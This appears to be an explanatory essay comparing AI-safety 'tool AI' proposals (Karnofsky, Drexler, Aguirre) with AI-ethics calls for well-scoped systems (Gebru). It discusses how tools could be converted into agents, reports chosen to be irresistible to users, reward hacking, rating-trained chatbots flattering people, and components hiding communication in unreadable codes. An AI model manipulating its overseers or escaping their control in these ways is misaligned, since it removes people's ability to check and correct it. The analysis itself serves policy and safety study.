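# Tool AI and Well-Scoped AI: Do Safety and Ethics Proposals Describe the Same Systems?

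## What are the two proposals, and who makes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. Some critics want them to stop and build useful tools instead, and these critics come from two research communities that seldom work together. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI under control, propose "tool AI". AI ethics researchers, who study what AI does to people and societies, propose "well-scoped systems".

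Anthony Aguirre makes the case from the safety side. He is a physics professor and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) urged governments to close what he calls the "gates" to AGI and to encourage powerful AI that people can still control. He has continued to argue for such AI, and in the notes to a May 2026 podcast episode, the institute summed up his newer essays as a case for "purpose-built AI tools under meaningful human control".

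Timnit Gebru makes the proposal from the ethics side. She is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google pushed her out in December 2020. Fortune (2022) described her as a prominent insider critic of the industry during her time there. She now directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded after leaving Google. "You want to create a specific tool for a specific context," she said in an interview published ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres had already made the argument more formally in a paper for the journal *First Monday*. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes that paper and quotes their advice to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety".

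Aguirre and Gebru are not allies, although the phrases "tool AI" and "well-scoped AI" might suggest that they are. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about Gebru and Torres's paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, linked to a news story about a $665 million gift to Aguirre's institute and labelled the gift a "TESCREAL donation". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a cluster of overlapping movements that Gebru and Torres hold responsible for the race to AGI. Torres said at a live Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that they coined the acronym because listing all the movements had made the paper unmanageable. The label is contentious, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether it is informative. But its use here does show that Gebru's institute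 groups Aguirre's with the people building AGI rather than with those resisting it.

### The two communities

AI safety grew out of philosophical writing about machines more intelligent than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Later researchers turned Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worries into engineering problems such as "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

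People in this field most fear that humanity will lose control of such a machine and be unable to get it back. In *The Problem* (2024), research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Aguirre argues that this loss of control could happen even without a hostile machine, because companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to systems that work faster than they do. He writes that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it", and adds that many of the dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want.

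AI ethics draws on social science and applied ethics as well as computer science, and its researchers mostly study systems already in use. They ask whom a system hurts, who is accountable for the harm, and whose interests it serves. According to Roytburg and Miller, when an AI system goes wrong, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an old inequality that the system has absorbed from its data and spread more widely.

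The central fears here are harm to people now, the exploitation of workers and data, and the concentration of power. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that the companies pursuing AGI end up "stealing data, killing the environment, exploiting labor". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the exploitation of data workers to the goal of building a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. Because machines learn from data, somebody would have to turn all of human experience into data. Gebru illustrates the concentration of power with small companies that make software for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages. When Meta announced one model that would translate among two hundred languages, potential investors told some of these companies to close. Researchers at the AI Now Institute also complain that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability", which gives government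 officials an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting their citizens.

These lists overlap more than one would expect from the quarrel. Aguirre also worries about a few giant companies absorbing the economy, about lost jobs, and about AI that manipulates its users. The two sides differ in which problems they put first. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to extinction takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is hurting today. Those on the engineering side reply that a demand for "justice" gives a programmer little to implement.

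Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two camps are. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The split is less clear among individual researchers, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both sides.

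Aguirre and Gebru don't speak for everyone in their fields. Plenty of safety research aims to make very advanced AI controllable, not to prevent it, and Roytburg and Miller mention a laboratory named Safe Superintelligence. Among ethics researchers, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, take a milder position than Gebru's. They argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for the goals they choose.

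### The terms

Three properties of AI systems matter throughout the argument.

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each step. A bot that places bids in an online auction while its owner sleeps is quite autonomous, though it does only one task and needs little skill. Generality is the range of tasks and subjects a system can handle. A small language model on a phone might draft an email, summarise an article and explain a recipe, all passably. Capability, which Aguirre calls "intelligence", is how well a system performs the tasks it handles. A good chess program beats every human player but can only play chess.

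Each of those examples is high on one property and low on at least one other, so it helps to distinguish the three. Aguirre's proposal is based on the danger of combining all three.

Gebru uses "generality" as a criticism. "There is a push for generality in machine learning," she said in a talk reported by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. "I'm totally against that". Bender separates three meanings of the word. A system can generalise by working on examples its makers did not use in building it. Nobody objects to that, since a transcription program that could transcribe only the voices in its training recordings would be worthless. A learning method can be general if engineers can apply it to many kinds of data, producing a separate specialised system each time. Bender, like Gebru, objects to the third meaning, the ambition to build one system that learns as flexibly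 as people do.

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. The transcription program, for example, turns speech into text. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from broad data and can serve many uses that their makers never specified. Aguirre's practical test for telling the two apart is whether people can predict the kinds of things a system will do. They can't predict a strong chess program's next move, but they know it will play chess. A general-purpose model can surprise them even with the kinds of things it turns out to do.

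An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, while a more passive system only gives answers. For example, a passive system might list flights to Lisbon, while an agent would buy the ticket. The difference is a matter of degree, because a person may approve all of an agent's actions, only the important ones, or none. Agents can also be narrow, like the auction bot.

AGI is the hardest of the terms to define. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) found no agreed definition, and the ones they collected set very different tests. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able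 to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A program that wrote excellent legal briefs would partly meet OpenAI's definition but fail Wozniak's test. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that no choice among these tests is neutral, because each rests on a judgement about which abilities matter; OpenAI's definition, for instance, leaves out unpaid work.

Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, and can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no single human meets this standard, which is closer to what a large group of experts could do together. His example is a system that could analyse all the patient data in a major hospital, design treatments, run the clinical trials and draw up the staff rota. Superintelligence goes well beyond this, outperforming whole organisations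 of experts.

Gebru and Torres object that AGI is undefined, and they do not propose a threshold of their own. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part, they call AGI an "imagined system" and group it with "undefined systems" that nobody can properly test for safety.

Aguirre and Gebru both say that nobody should build AGI, but they are making different claims. Aguirre opposes building a particular kind of machine for now. He allows that humanity might one day decide to build something like it, after long deliberation and with strong guarantees of safety. If Gebru and Torres are right, waiting would not help, because a system for everything would be as hard to test in fifty years as it is today. Specifying what it was for would make it easier to test, but it would then no longer be a system for everything.

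### Comparing what the definitions select

The wording of the two proposals cannot settle whether both sides want the same AI, because different descriptions can fit the same systems. Suppose one school bans cameras and another bans telephones, for different reasons. Teachers at the two schools would confiscate nearly the same objects today, since most phones now have cameras, but in 1990 they would have confiscated quite different ones. Two rules can therefore cover the same things for a while because of what happens to exist, and stop doing so when somebody invents something new.

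People can also use the same word to mean different things, as Aguirre and Gebru probably do with "tool". Aguirre's examples of tool AI include advanced coding assistants, and his definition allows for human-level general-purpose AI. Gebru uses "specific tool" to mean something like a program that looks for tumours in medical images. She is dismissive of the idea of a cheaper ChatGPT, asking, "Why do we need chatbots?" The two would probably agree about the tumour program, at least about its purpose, but probably not about the coding assistant.

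The reliable way to compare the proposals is to check whether actual systems would pass each one. Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) all describe what a system can do. Gebru also cares about how a system was made, including where the data came from and who did the work. Two transcription programs might produce identical text from every recording, even though one was trained on speech that a community chose to contribute and the other on recordings taken without permission. Gebru would distinguish between these programs even though they don't differ in any of Aguirre's three properties.

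Aguirre and Gebru are both asking companies to change direction, and to give up or restrict products that people already use. In March 2025, Aguirre described the leading general-purpose systems as mostly tool-like, largely because they were not yet competent enough to be trusted with complicated actions. In late 2026, the leading models are general and increasingly work as agents.

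## What did "tool AI" first mean?

The idea of tool AI took shape in an argument about whether to donate to the Singularity Institute, a charity that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. The institute's staff expected somebody to build a machine far more intelligent than any person. They wanted to work out beforehand how to give it goals that people could live with, and they called this "Friendly AI".

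In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% even if its researchers designed a Friendly machine and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought people would be much safer with a machine that worked out what to do and left them to do it.

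### Reporting instead of acting

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. When a driver asks for directions, the program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. The driver can then follow it, ask for a different one, or decide not to go. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes but has no reason to trick him into taking one.

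Karnofsky turned this into a general definition. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. For a route planner, the action is a route, the parameter might be the speed of the journey, and the data are the map and traffic reports. The tool then explains the calculation to a person: what the best action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. The agent instead carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

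He had sketched a fuller version a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In simplified form, the program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed works like this:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, D)
    score = goal(outcome)
best = the action with the highest score
report(best)
```

The first line turns a person's request into a way of scoring outcomes. The program then predicts what each action would lead to, scores the result, and reports the action with the highest score. Changing `report` to `carry_out` would make it an agent. As written, the program has no instruction to bring about the best outcome, and Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to say such a program wants anything.

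Some people had told Karnofsky that a program like this would need to gather data, which is itself a way of acting. He answered that the data set D is fixed. If more data would help, the program can include that in its report and explain how to get it. His answer on self-improvement was similar. Engineers could let a tool improve its own code for a set number of rounds, then stop the process and keep the better tool. One reader, commenting in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, took him to mean that the tool could propose new code for itself but people would have to install it.

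Karnofsky called his machine a "tool-AGI" and expected it to handle any subject. In the emails he imagined a user entering the goal of becoming powerful and getting back directions, as a driver gets directions to an address. Tallinn suspected that such a system would have to be narrow, and safe only because it was bad at something important, such as programming or predicting people. Karnofsky said it need not be narrow, and Tallinn then agreed to assume a machine that could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams. Karnofsky's tool was therefore meant to be general and highly capable, and to lack only autonomy.

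Karnofsky claimed only that this would keep the machine from designing superweapons and taking over the world unprompted. He told Tallinn that it would still be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought the first unscrupulous owner could use it to do both.

In 2011 Karnofsky described his tool as a kind of oracle, a system that only answers questions, but by 2012 he distinguished the two. His tool would have no goal of its own. The oracles he had read about in the institute's work were agents, either locked in a box or carefully designed to have the goal of being helpful. Both kinds would have goals of their own, which their makers would have to control or get exactly right.

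Tallinn objected that anyone could convert the tool into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried out that action. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion would probably be easy, but thought people would wait until they were very confident it was safe.

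Tallinn also distrusted the `predict` step, which he called "a rug" for hiding every possible problem. He asked what the machine would do with a hard question, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running, and suggested that it might take over more and more hardware to work on the answer. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them, and that he could not see how a calculation on fixed data would interfere with the world. By the end, Tallinn saw less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI.

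### Choosing a plan and explaining it

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He allowed that a tool might be the right thing to build, but denied that it was simple, or so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it.

He first criticized the loop in Karnofsky's program, which goes through every possible action. No real planner can do that, even for a road map. A sensible designer would use a method that estimates the remaining distance and explores the promising roads first. Faster versions of this method may miss the shortest route, but they can guarantee one that is not much longer.

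Harder problems require more invention. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a given solution but finding the shortest solution is very difficult. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that at least one position needs twenty moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. People have no built-in procedure for this, so they had to study the problem and invent one. A machine that planned better than humanity would likewise have to do original research and write new programs. Its plans would depend on both its goal and which ideas its search happened to reach.

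Yudkowsky was right about the loop, which makes it hard to believe that a tool-AGI would be as easy to follow as Google Maps. Karnofsky's distinction still holds, because a program can search by any method and then only report its results. But some of the danger arises earlier, during the search. As one reader commented under Yudkowsky's reply, a system that runs its own experiments and writes its own programs is potentially much riskier than a chess program with a fixed method, even if neither ever acts on its conclusions.

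His second criticism concerned the report that the tool gives its user. An accurate explanation of why a chess computer recommends a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool-AGI recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, scientists may be unable to check the claim. Its makers might then require it to favor plans that people can understand. But the program would then have to choose its words by their effect on the reader's mind, which can go wrong.

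Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies, accurately, that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient ends their life in despair. The disease is then gone at no cost, which technically satisfies the request.

Even a report with no such effect has to leave things out. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky described two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful report would mention the music. But every action has countless consequences, including changes to the position of every speck of dust in the house, and no report could list them all. The program needs a model of what people care about to decide which ones to include. Friendly AI researchers were already trying to solve this problem, which Karnofsky had hoped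 to avoid.

How much an omission matters depends on the plan. Google Maps leaves out many things drivers care about, such as whether a road is frightening at night, but drivers accept this because they can turn round. Users can also ask a tool follow-up questions. Both remedies are much weaker when a plan can't be reversed and is too complicated for anyone to know what to ask. Since Karnofsky wanted his tool for problems far beyond human ability, he could not rely on users to notice what was missing.

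Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, took the criticism further in *Tools versus agents*, writing that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. He imagined a plan that began with three murders. People would stop after the first or second, so the plan would fail, and a tool that ranked plans by their chance of success would put it near the bottom. The top plans would be ones that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concluded that Karnofsky was in effect asking for plans that people would find irresistible.

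The discussion under Armstrong's post showed that P is ambiguous. The tool might score each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what would happen after the tool displayed it, including how people would react. A misleading description gets a higher score only on the second reading. Karnofsky's definition fits the first reading better, so Armstrong's conclusion doesn't automatically follow from it. But engineers can easily build the second kind of tool by accident. Companies now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, which rewards answers that people like, whether or not they are true.

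Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideally intelligent agent. He suggested a program that would calculate AIXI's best course of action, print it in readable form by a fixed method, and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the advice looked safe, carry out the advice by other means, and repeat. Once they trusted the results, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky saw the tool partly as a way to test goals before anyone gave them to an agent, and he evidently did not mean to rule out agents permanently.

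Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has nothing readable to print. It predicts only its own future inputs, by combining an enormous number of possible programs, and nobody can tell which parts of those programs stand for people or houses. Karnofsky answered that he could not read the inner workings of Google Maps either, but its map let him understand the result. Yudkowsky thought this comparison showed very little about a machine as complicated as a brain. He conceded that engineers might one day build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read, though he expected it to be hard. They left the disagreement unresolved because it was about future engineering, and neither could settle it by argument.

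Yudkowsky also argued that removing the last line of the program would leave four parts that nobody knew how to make: one to understand the request, one to model the world, one to find a plan and one to explain it. An agent needs most of the same parts. He compared critics who thought his researchers' skills would be useless for a tool to someone who believed that an expert in selling oranges could not sell bananas. This is a good reason to want safety specialists on such a project, but a weaker reply to Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer than an agent. If a shared fault leads both machines to produce the same terrible plan, the people using the tool still have a chance to refuse it.

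Karnofsky had also called the tool the natural default, arguing that practically all software can work as an adviser. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Programmers were already more interested in self-driving cars than in better route maps. People notice advisory software because they interact with it directly. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* recounts that the writer Gwern later went further, arguing that agents would also be more intelligent and more profitable than tools.

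### When a search behaves like a goal

Nick Bostrom discussed tools and oracles at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the "castes" into which he divided advanced AI. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues long-range aims without waiting for commands. According to a reader's quotation in *Superintelligence 16*, Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

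An oracle might therefore be a tool, or it might be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. A pocket calculator is an oracle of the first kind, superhuman but extremely narrow. Bostrom thought that anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably also build another kind of generally capable AI. Choosing an oracle over a genie changes how people try to keep control, but it doesn't limit what they can eventually do with the system, because the types can more or less imitate one another. Like Karnofsky, Bostrom warned that a bad owner might misuse an oracle that works perfectly.

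Bostrom objected that a tool for problems nobody knows how to solve has to search for new methods, whereas ordinary programs mostly follow methods that programmers chose in advance. According to SuperSummary, a study guide to the book, he worried that the search may find a dangerous solution, or that the system may start to behave like an agent without anyone having planned it. A powerful search for whatever scores highest is hard to tell apart from the pursuit of a goal. He suggested that people might do better to build an agent deliberately, with precautions, than to get one by accident.

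One member of the reading group applied this to Google Maps itself. If the service started sending drivers along different roads to reduce congestion, and learned from where they actually went, answering a request for a route from home to work would mean deciding how to move thousands of people around a city. If it counted only completed journeys, it might learn to favour a road with more accidents, because drivers who never arrived wouldn't lower its score. The service would still only make suggestions, which drivers could ignore, but they couldn't see what it was optimising.

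Bostrom's argument is much less worrying for a narrow tool. An ordinary route planner searches only through routes, so the worst it can find is a bad route. A tool-AGI searches through everything anyone could do, including fraud and the release of a virus. The danger comes from the generality that Karnofsky wanted to keep. Another member of the group was somewhat reassured by traditional software, because a programmer can pause the search and see exactly what the next step will be. That member thought only opaque systems could produce an agent unnoticed. Neural networks are opaque in this sense, a category that now includes all leading AI models.

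### Many services instead of one machine

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed dividing the work of a single general AI among separate systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how people actually produce AI. Researchers and engineers develop systems that perform tasks for people, and Drexler calls these tasks services. Translation is one of his main examples, since a program could translate better than any human without being able to do anything else.

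Drexler calls the full model "comprehensive AI services". The services can become comprehensive because some of them develop new services. Suppose a clinic needs to translate between two languages that no existing system covers. One service might plan the project, while others collect recordings, train a model and test it. The clinic would end up with a program that only translates. The collection of services could keep growing this way until it covered practically everything a general agent could do. For Drexler, general intelligence is this ability to develop new capabilities, and it belongs to the collection as a whole.

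AI research also consists of tasks, so the services could speed it up. In Drexler's model, this improvement happens across many laboratories and products, no system has to modify itself, and people can monitor it from outside. Earlier writers had worried about a single machine rewriting itself until nobody could stop it. A service can also have wide knowledge of the world. Drexler notes that such knowledge makes a translator better and that developers train translation systems on open-ended text.

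Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". Customers want tasks done, and an agent would need the same range of abilities to do them. Separate services can also compete and check one another's work. One objection is that a single agent would be more convenient. With separate services, somebody has to define each task, choose the services and combine the results, and a company that left all this to an agent might move faster than its rivals. Drexler doubts that competition gives people much reason to hand over their strategic decisions, as opposed to quick tactical ones.

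Drexler also responds to the worry about irresistible plans. Developers can train an adviser to predict the results of each option, assuming the client takes it, and to present the options with their drawbacks, benefits and risks. This training doesn't reward the adviser for getting the client to agree. It turns the first of the two readings of P into a design rule. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

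Drexler's case against the convenience of agents was partly a forecast of what people would buy, and it looks weaker now than it did in 2019. A single general-purpose model can translate, write software and analyse data, and companies increasingly sell such models as agents. This does not refute Drexler, because his scheme allows for agents as one product among many. But customers do seem to value a system that combines different services without their help.

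According to *Book Review*, a *Slate Star Codex* post about his report, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a self-improving general agent, perhaps just for fun. He hopes that powerful services will already exist by then, so that people can use some to detect the rogue agent and others to plan how to contain it. This depends on the services coming first, and they could also bring the danger closer. Drexler's own list of risks includes services that help people develop dangerous agents or give criminals more power. Aguirre later drew on Drexler's model in describing what to build instead of AGI.

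### Where the generality goes

Karnofsky and Drexler agree that people can have the benefits of very intelligent machines without giving any machine open-ended goals, and that people should make the important decisions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubt that leaving out the last step, in which the machine acts, is enough to achieve this, though they do not call it impossible.

The versions differ in how much one system is meant to cover. Suppose a government wants to end malaria. With Karnofsky's tool, officials would ask one system the whole question, and it would consider drugs, insecticides, budgets and politics together and return a plan. With Drexler's services, they might use one system to design a drug, another to map mosquitoes and a third to compare budgets. A planning service could propose how to combine the results, but its job would end there. Each system would have a task that someone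 could write down, and officials could still get help with any part of the problem.

A law against general-purpose systems would therefore ban Karnofsky's tool-AGI, although it never acts. The same law would permit most of Drexler's services, including some that act without supervision inside a small task. It would be hard to apply to the service that develops other services, which does only one job but can extend the collection to almost any subject. A law against autonomous systems would instead allow the tool-AGI and forbid a narrow trading program. Neither law would address Gebru's complaints about how companies obtain their data. Karnofsky's definition
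 refers to the data only as D, and he did not ask who had supplied it or on what terms.

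## What would proposals to halt AGI still allow to be built?

Karnofsky and Drexler described systems that engineers could choose to build. Aguirre wants governments to ban building certain systems, so he needs rules that an official could apply to a particular system. He drew the line between permitted and banned systems differently in 2023 and 2025.

### From a limit on capability to tool AI

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that nobody should train a neural network to outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was about as good as a typical person at many such tasks. He counted it as inside what he called the Gate, and anything well beyond it as outside. He proposed to enforce this limit by restricting the computation used to train and run models, since more computation had reliably produced more capable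 models.

That rule did not depend on whether a system acted by itself. A machine that surpassed the top experts in every subject would have been outside the Gate even if it only answered questions.

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Aguirre kept the Gate and the limit on computation but moved the main danger to what he calls the triple intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He named the systems on the safe side "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that does not become their rival or replacement. The safe side now includes oracles. Aguirre expects "huge utility" from oracles that are both clever and general, and he encourages companies to keep building them.

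Traces of the older rule remain. Aguirre still ends by urging people to keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level, and at one point he equates "full" AGI with superhuman general-purpose AI, without mentioning autonomy. An oracle better than every expert at everything would break the older rule but fall outside the triple intersection. His detailed regulations follow the triple intersection, so he would probably permit such an oracle under supervision if it stayed below the computation limit.

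### Counting the properties

Aguirre's three least worrying examples appear in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of his chapter on tool AI. Each has only one of the three properties: the auction bot is autonomous, the small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable.

Systems with two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) are more useful and more dangerous than systems with one. A personal assistant that books travel and answers letters by itself, but isn't especially good at either, is autonomous and general but weak. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is autonomous and capable but narrow. An oracle that answers questions brilliantly on any subject but takes no action is general and capable but passive. Aguirre, who compares a tool to a chainsaw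 and AGI to a pet tiger, calls all of these systems manageable with a lot of effort but doesn't promise that they are harmless.

To turn this into regulation, he has to say when a property counts as strong. Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out complicated, multi-step real-world tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system does many things nobody specifically trained it for and can readily learn more. Capability is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

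By these definitions, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is strong only in capability. Aguirre rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board and video games without being told the rules, as strong in both. Calling a game-playing program "general" is rather generous, and a regulator might well disagree.

Aguirre then sorts systems into five tiers. Several tiers require a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use.

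| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use; may include a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Approved safety case with much stronger guarantees, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
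| 4 | Any model above the limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Surprisingly, a developer could apply for permission to build systems in tier 3 of this table, even though that tier is the triple intersection, where Aguirre insists the Gate must stay closed. Only tier 4 is banned altogether, and only until governments agree internationally to raise the limit.

He expects the conditions for tier 3 to keep companies out. A company would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level, and show that its system was controllable, aligned with human values and hard to misuse. Nobody currently knows how to do this for a fully autonomous AGI. But the rule is not a ban, because a company that thought it had found a way could ask for approval.

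### Making AGI too expensive to risk

Regulation takes years to write, so Aguirre wants to change the law on liability first. Today a person harmed by an AI system would usually have to show that a particular company was at fault. For systems in the triple intersection, Aguirre would impose strict liability, which would make the developer responsible for any harm even if the developer had been careful. Courts already apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Responsibility would extend to every company involved in making the system, and those companies would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence, and in the worst cases they could face criminal penalties.

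Aguirre hopes that companies facing these costs would decide not to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy. If they went ahead anyway, a judge could order them to stop.

Liability might deter a cautious company, but it is weak against the harm Aguirre fears most, which is humanity losing control of AI. A company couldn't compensate anyone after that, and executives who are sure their system is safe won't expect to pay. Aguirre recognises that liability is the wrong way to prevent disasters on that scale, and treats it as a quick first step, backed by licensing and a hard limit on computation.

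He would also directly forbid some kinds of work, including work on systems that replicate and evolve, systems designed to escape confinement, systems that can improve themselves without people, and AI made deliberately deceptive and malicious. Some of these systems could be fairly narrow. For example, the ban would cover a computer worm that rewrote itself to get past security software, even if it had no knowledge of subjects like history or medicine.

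### Who gets an exemption

A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three dangerous properties. The law would then treat the developer like any other company. Aguirre calls these exemptions safe harbours, and defines them as follows:

- A weak system performs below the level of human experts at the tasks it is for.
- A narrow system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and its makers designed and trained it specifically for them.
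- A passive system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after someone makes modest changes to it.

The developer would write a safety case, and an official agency or an auditor it approves would decide whether to accept it. Two other exemptions cover systems that use comparatively little computation and systems with strong enough safety guarantees.

Whether a system counts as "narrow" depends on how it was made as well as what it does. AlphaFold easily qualifies. But suppose a company instructs a general-purpose model to answer only questions about tax. The product looks narrow to its customers, but the model was trained on far more than tax and still has its other abilities. Under a strict reading of Aguirre's definition, it would not be narrow, so the company would have to claim that it was weak or passive instead.

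Some systems don't fit either description neatly. Aguirre points out that driving sounds like a narrow task but that a car needs a lot of general knowledge to do it reliably. For example, a driver who has lived among children expects a child to follow a ball that rolls into the road. He also suggests using half of a computing budget for general training and half for a few specialities. The resulting system would be superhuman at, say, chemistry and roughly human at everything else. It would fit his definition of tool AI, but it would hardly be narrow.

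Narrow systems would still be subject to other rules. An AI with expert knowledge of virology could help someone make a biological weapon, so Aguirre would supervise it more closely than its tier suggests, even if it was narrow and passive. The limit on computation would also apply to narrow systems, though few would come near it. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, which puts it millions of times below his proposed limit.

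Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies less on grades and exemptions. As Aguirre describes it, all development of the most advanced AI would go through a single international body, and the rules would be clear prohibitions. He endorses this plan too but thinks it would need even more political will than his own. Clear prohibitions are easier to enforce, but Aguirre's tiers give developers a reason to make a product slightly less autonomous or slightly narrower, since each step down brings lighter rules.

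### Keeping people in charge

Aguirre would permit some quite powerful systems if people remained in control of them, and he sets two conditions for this.

The first condition is that people take a central part in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. A doctor who uses an AI to compare treatments, and then chooses one with the patient, meets it. A hospital that lets the AI choose and asks a doctor to sign the form probably doesn't, even though a person approves every treatment. Aguirre gives no test for telling the two cases apart.

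The second condition applies to whatever the system does by itself. Its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, estimate the probability that those limits fail, and justify the estimate. For example, they might prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones.

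Both conditions matter most for what he calls composite systems, in which several limited components, some AI and some ordinary software, work together. A city redesigning its bus routes, for example, might use one model to forecast where people will travel, a conventional program to work out timetables, and a language model to explain the options to the council, which picks one. Officials may not understand how the forecasting model reaches its numbers, but they can read the numbers and compare them with last year's.

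Aguirre borrows this idea partly from Drexler's services. He allows individual components to be opaque, provided none of them is close to AGI. The combined system can then be both highly general and highly capable, and it stays out of the triple intersection only because people supervise how the parts fit together. If the council let the system carry out its own choices, much of the safety would be lost even if the components stayed the same.

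The arrangement also has a drawback. Aguirre would have AI components exchange information in a form people can understand, but they could probably do it faster in a code people can't read, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to use one. He does close one loophole by counting the computation of every neural network that contributes to an answer, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by dividing one enormous model into ten large ones.

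### Oracles that are easy to convert

The permission for oracles is less secure than it first appears, because a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it act alone, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. If Tallinn was right that a trivial program could turn a tool into an agent, a highly intelligent general oracle would belong in tier 3 with AGI as soon as it was built, even if no one ever wrote that program.

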